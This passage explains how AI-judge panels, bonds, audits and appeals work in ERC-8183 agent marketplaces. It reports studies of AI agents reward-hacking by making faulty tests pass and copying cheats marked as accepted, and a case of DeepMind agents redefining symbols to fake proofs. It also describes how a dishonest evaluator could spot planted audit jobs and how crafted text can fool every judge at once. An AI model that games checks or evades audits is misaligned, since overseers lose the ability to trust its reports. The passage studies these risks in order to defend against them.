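| Chance of punishment | Minimum bond per evaluator | Locked up by five evaluators | Lost income per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,704 | 18,519 | 30 |
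| 50% | 6,667 | 33,333 | 55 |
| 10% | 33,333 | 166,667 | 274 |
| 1% | 333,333 | 1,666,667 | 2,740 |

In the last row, the five evaluators would need about 13,700 USDC in fees to cover their lost income, which is more than the study costs. Honest evaluators will also want compensation for the risk of losing a bond by mistake. With a bond of 33,333 USDC, a 1% chance of a mistaken penalty costs an evaluator an expected 333 USDC per job. Mistaken penalties are most likely on subjective work, where *q* is low and bonds are already large.

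### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel can also correct honest mistakes if its judges' mistakes are unrelated. If each of nine such judges wrongly approves 20% of bad studies, a majority will approve only about 2% of them. But judges that share training data, or that read the same misleading paragraph, tend to make the same mistakes.

The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same studies. A panel of *n* judges with the same correlation between every pair is worth

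n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and ρ = 0.5, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or two.

Sun and colleagues use this number to limit how often the majority can be wrong. If each judge errs with probability *e*, below one half, the share of wrong votes has a variance of σ² = *e*(1 − *e*) / n_eff, and

chance of a wrong majority ≤ σ² / (σ² + (½ − *e*)²).

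For the nine judges, σ² is 0.16 / 1.8 ≈ 0.089, and the limit is 49.7%, which is a very weak guarantee when each judge is right 80% of the time. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. A majority can be wrong only if at least half the votes are wrong, and on average only 20% are, so the majority is wrong in at most 40% of cases.

The true rate is usually far below either limit, but for some panels, adding judges can't bring it below a certain level. For example, the judges might all copy the same verdict on half of all bad studies and judge independently on the other half. If the copied verdict is wrong 20% of the time, each judge still errs 20% of the time and ρ is still 0.5. The whole panel is then wrong on at least 0.5 × 20% = 10% of bad studies, whatever its size.

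| Judges | Worth in independent judges, if ρ = 0.5 | Wrong majorities with unrelated mistakes | Wrong majorities in the copying example | Upper limit from the formula, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 54% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 52% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0% | 10.0% | 47% |

To bound wrongful approvals this way, a client has to measure *e* and ρ only on bad studies, because judges that disagree about good work may still wrongly approve the same bad work.

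### Measurements of shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

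A model's brand was sometimes a poor guide to which other models shared its errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula, because they measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while ρ describes whether they go wrong on the same items.

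Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ itself. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

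The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those.

Several obvious remedies for correlation among the judges failed. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the full panel of nine. Asking the nine for step-by-step reasoning lowered their value to 1.94 independent judges. Giving more accurate models more weight barely helped. The most correlated pair, with a correlation of 0.603, came from rival companies and consisted of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

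Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which may explain some of the shared errors. But on 1,000 tasks that involved picking the better of two responses and had clear right answers, the nine models were still worth only 1.99 independent ones. The panel was right on 92.7% of these tasks, and its best member on 95.5%. Kohli used the right answers to identify the best member, whereas a client would first have to find it by testing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on long market reports.

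### Judges that prefer similar models

The model that wrote the study can also make the same mistakes as the judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the right answers. The researchers measured how similar two models were by how much more often they agreed than their accuracy alone would predict.

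Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this was deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

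Kim and colleagues found that much of this happens because a judge that gets something wrong marks the same error as correct when another model makes it. Their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that a judge's agreement with a related model isn't automatically independent verification.

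A provider that knows which models are on the panel could write its study using a model closely related to most of them. The client can ask which model the provider used but can't easily check the answer. Including a judge whose evidence doesn't come from a model's memory is safer, such as a program that compares figures with filings or a person who reads them.

Newer models may not solve the problem. Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. This trend was observed in models available by early 2025, so an operator still has to measure the models it plans to use.

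### A submission that fools every judge

The bond formula puts a price on bought votes, but a provider that fools the evaluators doesn't need to buy any. If a fake citation gets all five to approve the study without a bribe, the attack costs only what the provider spent on writing it.

Suppose the provider spends 300 USDC on practice runs to produce a worthless study that has a 20% chance of passing. Deception then costs 300 / 0.2 = 1,500 USDC per successful attack. With bonds of 6,667 USDC, bribery costs 10,000 USDC per success, so the provider chooses deception. Doubling the bonds raises the cost of bribery to 20,000 USDC but leaves the cost of deception at 1,500. Sun and colleagues prove that no bond can raise an attacker's lowest cost above the cost of inducing a shared mistake.

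A provider can also combine deceptive text with vote buying. If the text fools two of the five judges, the provider has to buy only one more vote, which lowers the cost from 10,000 USDC to 3,333.

Correlations measured on ordinary work probably understate this danger, because an attacker looks for texts that make the judges fail together. In the earlier tests, over half of the attacks that succeeded against one open model also worked on another. Bonds could still help indirectly by giving operators a reason to buy better models and test them, but only if someone eventually catches the mistakes.

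### A third judge under two voting rules

Sun and colleagues also tried small panels on their 120 rated chatbot answers, 72 of which people had rated below the bar. Qwen3.5 9B alone approved 19 of the 72. When they paired it with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and required both to approve, the pair approved 17.

This looks like a small improvement, but Gemma, the second judge, never voted against any of Qwen's wrongful approvals. The other two answers dropped out because Gemma returned no usable vote on them.

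Then the researchers added a third model, Ministral 3 3B, and the result depended on the voting rule:

| Panel | Approvals needed | Weaker answers approved, of 72 | Good answers refused, and missing decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemma | 2 of 2 | 17 | Starting point |
| Qwen, Gemma and Ministral | 3 of 3 | 13 | More of both |
| Qwen, Gemma and Ministral | 2 of 3 | 34 | Fewer of both |

Ministral, the newcomer, could only block approvals under unanimity, but under majority rule it could also help create them. Majority rule also took away the veto held by Qwen, the strictest judge on the panel. Gemma had accepted everything Qwen accepted whenever both returned a vote, so nearly all of the 17 extra approvals must have come from Gemma and Ministral without Qwen.

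Larger panels didn't help. The researchers formed every panel of one, three, five and seven members from their eight local models and applied majority rule. Single models approved between 19 and 67 of the weaker answers, and seven-member panels approved between 42 and 50. The median stayed at 44 or 45. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the weaker answers on their own, so adding members mostly made the panels uniformly lenient. A client that had tested the models and hired only the strictest would have had less than half as many wrongful approvals as with any panel of seven, though that model was also strict with good answers.

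### Concentrated votes in the Polymarket dispute

A panel with many members can still depend on a few if those few have far more votes than the others. In the Polymarket dispute over Ukraine's mineral deal, for example, UMA token holders had votes in proportion to the tokens they had staked.

CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) attributes the ruling that a deal existed to a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and was among the five largest stakers. That can't be the whole explanation, because a journalist's count put 5 million tokens at a quarter of the votes, which would make 1.3 million about 6.5%. Either the wallet had allies, or many other holders independently voted the same way.

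The financial evidence is also inconclusive. The wallet's tokens would have cost over $2 million, while the biggest winner in the market made about $55,000, so that profit alone wouldn't justify buying them. But the wallet's owner had been collecting the tokens for more than a year and could vote without using them up.

The stake is also a weak bond. According to *Accusations from the "Yes" Side*, part of a community guide to Polymarket, voters outside the final consensus lose 0.1% of their stake, or $2,000 on $2 million. Voters in the minority lose this money even when the majority is wrong, so a voter who expects a large holder to carry the vote has a reason to vote the same way.

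UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, gives a different reason to expect honest voting. He told DL News in 2025 that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that holders want the token to gain value, which it won't if the system is broken or manipulated. This argument has some force for the biggest holders. A 3% fall in the token's price would cost someone holding $2 million of it $60,000, more than the $55,000 that the luckiest bettor won. The argument is much weaker for a small holder with a large bet.

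Polymarket refused to give refunds. CoinDesk reported that Polymarket admitted the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure." UMA's supporters said the system had worked as intended.

UMA changed its procedure the following month. In *Recent Improvements to UMA's Optimistic Oracle*, which doesn't mention the Ukraine market, UMA announced that settling a dispute now takes 65% agreement instead of a simple majority. If a vote falls short, it goes to another round. Polymarket also has to issue its clarifications of the rules before a cut-off time, and voters see them before they vote.

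The higher threshold makes it harder to pass a false ruling. A holder with 25% of the votes now needs another 40%, up from just over 25%. But anyone who controls more than 35% can now block a correct ruling, which is the same trade-off as on the panel of five.

Later in 2025, UMA allowed only a list of addresses with a good record to propose outcomes. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. This reduces the number of disputes that reach a vote, but UMA's stakers still vote on those that do under *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the proposal to approve the new contract.

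Vague conditions also still cause disputes. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on peace with Iran got stuck in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent." Raising the stake or the threshold does not clarify for voters what the word was supposed to mean.

### Choosing the members, the voting rule and the bond

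The bond depends on the voting rule, and the best rule depends on the members, so it makes sense to choose the members first. For the 10,000 USDC study, the client or platform could proceed like this:

1. Let programs settle whatever they can, and put only the rest to a vote. If 7,000 USDC depends on the figures and 3,000 on the analysis, *g* for the panel is 3,000.
2. Run every candidate on the same good and bad studies, in plain and dressed-up versions. Record each vote as right, wrong or missing. Calculate the error rates and correlations separately for good and bad studies. Kohli's estimates settled down after about 200 items.
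3. Start with the best single judge. Add a member only if the panel then does better on studies that played no part in the selection. Kohli recommends caution if n_eff is less than half the number of members.
4. Give each known owner one vote, and name a reserve for members that don't answer in time.
5. Compare voting rules by what their mistakes cost.
6. Estimate *q* cautiously from false votes that somebody actually caught and punished. Planted jobs with known answers can raise it.
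7. Calculate the bond against a corrupt provider and against a corrupt client, and require the larger one.

The fifth step needs an estimate of how much of the incoming work is bad. Suppose tests show that a panel approves 10% of bad studies and refuses 20% of good ones when it must be unanimous, but approves 25% and refuses 5% under majority rule. For simplicity, assume the whole 10,000 USDC depends on the vote. A wrongful approval then costs the client 10,000 USDC, and a wrongful refusal costs the provider the 3,000 USDC it spent on the work.

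| Of 100 studies | Cost of mistakes under unanimity | Cost of mistakes under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad, 80 good | 20,000 + 48,000 = 68,000 | 50,000 + 12,000 = 62,000 |
| 40 bad, 60 good | 40,000 + 36,000 = 76,000 | 100,000 + 9,000 = 109,000 |

Majority rule costs slightly less than unanimity if a fifth of the studies are bad, but much more if two-fifths are. However, under unanimity with 20 bad studies, providers bear 48,000 of the total 68,000 USDC, and good providers may stop bidding.

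If the bond from the last step is more than evaluators will deposit, the client can reduce the amount at stake in each vote. Suppose the client divides the 10,000 USDC study into ten chapters and has the panel judge and pay for them one at a time. With three approvals needed and *q* at 0.5, the minimum bond falls from 6,667 to 667 USDC per chapter. An evaluator can reuse its bond for the next chapter once the challenge period for its last vote ends.

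## Auditing verdicts and correcting wrong ones

A bond deters a dishonest evaluator only if somebody finds its false votes. ERC-8183 doesn't assign anyone to look for them, so the client or the platform has to organise audits and decide in advance what happens to the money when an audit finds a mistake.

### Records an auditor needs

Suppose the battery report passed in March, and in May the client discovers that four of the ten sales figures are invented. The evaluator may have been fooled, careless or bribed. To find out which, an auditor needs:

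- the submitted file
- the acceptance condition, including the locked checklist
- the judge model's name, version and settings, and the full text of its prompt
- the web pages and other evidence, as they looked when the evaluator used them
- the verdict, with the marks and the model's output behind it

The payment code checks a receipt that contains hashes of much of this, but a hash only helps someone who still has the file. The client or an outside archive should therefore keep a full copy until the last date for an appeal or claim.

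Sun and colleagues used simulations to test a repair that stores the inputs and procedure behind each decision. It let them repeat the decision in 12 of 13 conditions. In the other, someone had altered the record, and a check detected the change but could not restore the original. A second copy held by someone else would solve that.

Participants in the *ERC-8210* thread, who were drafting a format for such records, disagreed about how precisely to name the model. One wanted only the company's name, because versions change quickly. Another wanted the exact version, so people could repeat a challenged decision and notice when an update had changed the pattern of verdicts. An auditor needs the exact version for both reasons.

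Repeating a decision doesn't show that it was right, so the auditor still has to compare the report with the acceptance condition.

### Why an approval proves so little

ERC-8183 lets the provider submit any reference to its work, such as a web link, and doesn't require a content hash. If the provider in the battery job submits a link to its report and the evaluator approves it, the blockchain will contain the same link, approval and payment of 970 USDC whether the report is sound or has four invented figures, so nobody can tell from the blockchain which report the client received.

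Sun and colleagues state this as a general result. Let *T* be the settlement record, and let *Y* be 1 if the work meets the acceptance condition and 0 if it doesn't. If the rules allow two valid histories with the same approved *T* but different values of *Y*, then no analysis of *T* can show whether the approval was wrongful. The solution is to store more information, such as a content hash and a proof that the file passed a stated check. That works for the sales figures, but the price analysis still needs a second opinion.

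Researchers examined the first 10,000 identities in the ERC-8004 registry on Ethereum and matched 980 public feedback records to them. They could retrieve 223 of the linked documents and parse 219, which covered only 12 agents. None of the 219 had a task or job identifier in any of the five places the researchers checked, so a reader can't use those fields to trace a review back to the work it describes.

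Of the 223 documents, 198 matched the hash in the registry, so most were authentic. Two documents referred to real payments from the reviewer to the agent, but neither identified the work each payment was for, and one named the wrong blockchain. The search covered only specific fields, so a reviewer could have mentioned a task in ordinary prose. The sample also did not include the busiest reviewer, who wrote 645 of the 980 records.

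The registry doesn't enforce such links. When the researchers submitted eight records in a local test, it accepted all of them, although seven had missing or inconsistent links to the task or payment. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) leaves application-specific logic to software outside the registry. The researchers added a check of that kind, which accepted only the consistent record.

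### Planted jobs

A planted job looks like an ordinary one, but the auditor already knows the right verdict. For battery reports, the procedure could be:

1. Take reports from finished jobs, with their owners' permission. Change some so that they clearly fail, for example by replacing four sales figures with numbers that aren't in the sources. Have people confirm that the others still pass.
2. Submit them through ordinary clients and providers who have agreed to help.
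3. Count approvals, rejections and missing verdicts separately for good and bad reports.
4. Retire each report once the evaluator could have learned that it was planted.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves one bad report in five, and an auditor plants 20 bad reports. The chance that the evaluator rejects all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so the auditor has about a 98.8% chance of catching at least one wrong approval.

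One wrongful approval doesn't prove much, though, because a careful evaluator that errs on 2% of bad reports will also slip at least once in 20 about a third of the time. The auditor can wait for more mistakes before it acts:

| Wrongful approvals needed for action, out of 20 | Evaluator that errs on 20% | Evaluator that errs on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% caught | 33.2% accused |
| 2 | 93.1% caught | 6.0% accused |
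| 3 | 79.4% caught | 0.7% accused |

An auditor could reasonably run more planted jobs after an evaluator's first mistake and reserve penalties for the third. Rare errors take far more testing to detect. If an evaluator wrongly approves 1% of bad reports, the auditor has an 18% chance of catching it with 20 planted jobs and would need 299 to reach 95%.

An auditor who controls both the client's and the provider's addresses gets most of the escrow money back. With the usual fees, the auditor loses 30 USDC for each wrongful approval and nothing for each rejection. But if the contract pays evaluators only for approvals, an honest evaluator who reads and rejects 20 bad reports earns nothing. At 5 USDC per reading, the auditor should reimburse the evaluator 100 USDC.

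The auditor needs the good reports too, to catch an evaluator that rejects everything.

### How an evaluator can recognise a planted job

An evaluator that recognizes the planted jobs can judge those carefully and keep approving everything else. The client addresses may reveal which jobs are planted. If they are all a day old and got their first coins from the auditor's wallet, anyone who can trace funding will notice. The reports can also reveal the planted jobs if the auditor always changes exactly four figures, and so can clients who never ask a question or complain about a bad report.

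The test weakens quickly as the evaluator recognises more of the planted reports. If the evaluator that errs on 20% of bad reports recognises half the planted ones and judges those correctly, its error rate in the audit falls to 10%, and the chance of catching it in 20 jobs falls from 98.8% to 87.8%. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance falls to 33.2%, the same as for the careful evaluator in the table.

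Using established clients and varying the faults makes planted jobs harder to recognize. But however well disguised, they can't expose an evaluator that cheats only for one friendly provider. None of the planted jobs comes from that provider, so the evaluator can judge them all honestly.

### Back-checks of real jobs

A back-check can catch that evaluator, because it examines the friendly provider's real work:

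1. After the verdict, draw a random sample of jobs, with approvals and rejections sampled separately. Neither the provider nor the evaluator should be able to predict which.
2. Give the stored file, acceptance condition and evidence to an evaluator with a different owner, a different judge model and no business with either side.
3. Hide the original verdict.
4. Send every disagreement to a person.

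Hiding the verdict matters because, in tests by Brown and colleagues, a false claim of expert review overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. The colleges in the Gujarat trial repeated 20% of readings, and rechecking the same share of jobs would be useful here. The provider that secretly held 5% of the stake sent worthless reports for the five jobs that its own evaluator judged. An auditor that rechecked one job in five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of drawing at least one of those reports.

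The second evaluator makes mistakes too. Suppose the auditor rechecks 100 approvals, ten of which were wrongful. The second evaluator might object to nine of those ten and also to five of the 90 sound reports. A person must then read 14 reports, and more than a third of the objections are unfounded. At $100 per report, this costs $1,400, compared with $10,000 for having people read all 100.

The client and the provider have to agree before the job starts that another company can read the report, so back-checks may not be possible for confidential work.

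### Monitoring pairs

The settlement record shows which evaluators repeatedly approve which providers, but not whether a single approval was wrongful. The auditor can group addresses that seem to share an owner, then count jobs and verdicts for each pair of provider and evaluator. The auditor then compares each pair's approval rate with the evaluator's rate for other providers and the provider's rate with other evaluators.

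Suppose both of those rates are 70%, but one pair has 20 approvals in 20 jobs. If approvals were independent, this would happen by chance about 0.08% of the time. But in a marketplace with 5,000 pairs that have the same rates and number of jobs, about four would have a perfect record by luck. A high rate is therefore a good reason to back-check that pair's jobs first, but not to punish anyone.

Honest specialisation produces the same pattern. An evaluator that judges only battery reports will repeatedly receive work from the few providers that write them, and a provider that writes good ones will nearly always pass. An honest pair can be distinguished by having someone else back-check the work, because the pair's approvals will hold up.

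If a random draw assigns evaluators, the number of a provider's jobs that each evaluator judges is also informative. An evaluator with 5% of the stake should judge about five of a provider's 100 jobs, and the probability of it judging at least 15 by chance is below one in a thousand. But if the evaluator holds 25% of the stake in a specialised pool, 25 jobs would be normal, so the auditor has to use the evaluator's share of the pool from which the evaluators were drawn.

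Colluders can stay below the threshold by spreading their jobs over many addresses or by mixing one worthless report in with 20 sound ones. A long job history doesn't show that a wallet is honest either. A developer at RNWY, a service that rates wallets, reported in the *ERC-8210* thread that the busiest wallet it tracked had 112,720 jobs but an activity score of only 18 out of 95. The score is RNWY's own measure, so it is better treated as a reason to investigate than as evidence of fraud.

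### How a wrongful approval can spread

A mistake that nobody catches can affect later work if other agents see that it passed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to treat the test's inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

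Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

To isolate the effect of the label, Vaid showed agents identical cheats with different labels. When the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it.

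Catching cheats immediately also gave only partial protection. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Each cheat was then shown to another agent, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of those 172 agents cheated too. One likely reason is that the record also showed them a method that worked.

Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate warned them, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. Cheating could also carry over to the next task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the rate for agents that started with an empty record.

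The effect isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

Something similar happened in a group of agents at Google DeepMind, without a planted cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The checker accepted the result, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

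Providers in a marketplace can't copy a wrongly approved battery report while it stays private, but they could if the platform published it as a model answer or if their agents shared a memory. The platform should therefore keep approved work out of shared libraries until the back-check is over. For code, Vaid recommends marking a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### Holding the payment

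An audit can recover the client's money most easily before the provider is paid. ERC-8183 pays as soon as an approval goes through, so any holding period has to come before that. The client can name a contract as the evaluator and have it hold each verdict for 14 days before sending it to the escrow. The client also has to set the job's expiry at least 14 days later than it otherwise would.

If the provider could earn 10% a year elsewhere, waiting 14 days for 970 USDC costs it about 3.70 USDC. That is a small cost for a single job, but a provider that depends on each payment to keep operating may not be able to wait. The delay helps only if somebody examines the work during those 14 days. If a back-check finishes on day 20, the evaluator can still lose its bond, but it is too late to stop the payment.

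### Appeals to a different evaluator

Either side could appeal during the holding period. In the forum thread on the draft standard by Crapis and colleagues, one participant suggested an optional arbitrator to re-examine the evaluator's decision, but the standard doesn't include one. A platform that adds appeals should send them to an evaluator with a different owner and model, and give that evaluator the stored evidence but not the first verdict.

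An appeal doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. Suppose each evaluator approves 10% of bad reports and refuses 20% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the loser always appeals and the second verdict is final, the second verdict decides every case, so the error rates stay at 10% and 20% even though each report is evaluated twice.

| | No appeals | Every loser appeals | Only wronged parties appeal |
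|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reports approved | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Good reports refused | 20% | 20% | 4% |

A deposit can bring about the last column. Suppose the side that appeals puts down 300 USDC and gets it back only if it wins. The average gain from an appeal is then:

- provider whose good report was refused: 0.8 × 970 − 0.2 × 300 = 716 USDC
- provider whose bad report was refused: 0.1 × 970 − 0.9 × 300 = −173 USDC
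- client that received a bad report: 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 300 = 870 USDC
- client that received a good report: 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 300 = −40 USDC

A deposit of 150 USDC would have been too small, because a client with a good report could expect to gain 80 USDC by appealing and hoping the second evaluator made a mistake. The right amount depends on the error rates, so the platform has to measure them. Appeals also help less if the second evaluator tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. A good provider without 300 USDC to spare can't appeal.

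### Claims against collateral

Once the provider has been paid, the client needs another source of money. *ERC-8210* proposes that providers set some aside in advance. For the battery report, it would work like this:

1. The provider deposits its own money in an assurance account and commits, say, 1,000 USDC of it to this job. It names the client as beneficiary and sets an expiry date.
2. If a covered event happens, the client files a claim with evidence.
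3. A *resolver*, who should be independent of both the provider and the evaluator, approves or denies the claim and sets the amount.
4. After an approval, anyone can trigger the payout.

The collateral covers a job that ends in rejection or expiry, a formally disputed verdict, and a provider's failure to let a payment go through. It can therefore also compensate a client that got its 1,000 USDC back but lost a sale because the report never came. No insurer or shared fund backs the provider, so the client can't recover more than the provider committed. Each commitment allows only one claim, to discourage spam.

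The resolver also needs supervision. The proposers suggested that the first resolvers deposit at least five times the largest claim they may decide, which would be 5,000 USDC here, and asked whether that amount was right.

The first version doesn't protect the client if the provider secretly runs the evaluator. The job then ends as Completed with no dispute on record, and the proposers acknowledged that the contract would refuse the claim. Their draft code for a second version adds separate cover for such collusion, which relies on an outside service to attest that the provider and evaluator weren't independent. On 5 July 2026, the original specification was still waiting for an editor to merge it, according to a progress report in the *ERC-8210* thread.

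A later participant in that thread argued that better detection of linked addresses would leave a deeper problem unsolved. The parties that create the event needed for a claim are often the ones who cheated, and they can block the claim by not creating it. The participant also pointed out that a provider may have no right to claim. If a client acts as its own evaluator and rejects a sound report, the provider is the victim, but the client is the named beneficiary of the collateral.

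Paying a resolver's forfeited deposit to the person who complained also tempts people to invent disputes for profit. The participant had chosen to destroy such deposits in their own system, and accepted that fewer people would then look for misconduct. Destroying the deposit protects honest resolvers but leaves genuine victims without compensation, so it only suits jobs where victims can be repaid from another source.

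### Human arbitration

The parties can also agree to let a human arbitrator settle disputes. An arbitrator can hear arguments about vague wording or bad faith that no checklist covers, and courts will generally enforce the award. But an order to repay 970 USDC is of little use against an anonymous address, so the client has to know the person or company behind it. If the money is still in the holding contract, the contract can instead accept the arbitrator's signature as the final verdict.

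The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* is meant to make this cheaper. The parties submit documents and check the tool's summaries of their arguments. The tool then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. Both sides have to opt in. As of mid-2026, it handled only two-party construction disputes without a live hearing, so the battery report would not have qualified. The association expected to add other kinds of dispute later that year.

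The association puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. Little evidence supports these figures so far, because Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. The association's new panel for blockchain disputes, launched in July 2026, suits the battery job better (American Arbitration Association, *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026).

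Using AI can also make an arbitration award easier to overturn. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel decision in Canada that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Parties who want an award to stand therefore have reason to make sure the human arbitrator really examines the evidence.

### Cost, delay and who bears the loss

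The table compares the four remedies for the 1,000 USDC report. The minimum of 1,000 USDC for arbitration is an assumption, and a full case could cost much more.

| Remedy | Cost | Delay | Finality | Most the client can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding period | About 3.70 USDC in lost income | 14 days on every job | Ends when the escrow pays | 1,000 USDC |
| Appeal | A second evaluation; 300 USDC deposit at risk | A few days, on appealed jobs only | Second verdict is final | 1,000 USDC, if the contract still holds the verdict |
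| *ERC-8210* claim | Collateral locked on every job, plus the resolver's pay | Until the resolver decides | One claim per commitment | The collateral |
| Human arbitration | At least 1,000 USDC | Weeks or months | Binding, but a court can set it aside | Whatever the client can collect |

For a job of this size, a short holding period with one appeal is probably best. Arbitration makes more sense for the 50,000-dollar study, where its cost is a small part of what the client could lose.

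If the provider of a worthless report has already been paid and has no collateral, the client loses the 1,000 USDC, less any fees that the evaluator and the platform agreed beforehand to return. An evaluator's bond can cover the loss, but only if somebody proves misconduct in time and the contract pays the bond to the client instead of destroying it.

When an evaluator wrongly refuses a sound report, the provider bears the loss. The provider can ask the client to post collateral in advance or charge every client more to cover the risk. If evaluators wrongly refuse 5% of sound reports and nobody corrects them, a provider has to charge about 1,053 USDC per report to average what it would earn at 1,000 USDC without those mistakes.
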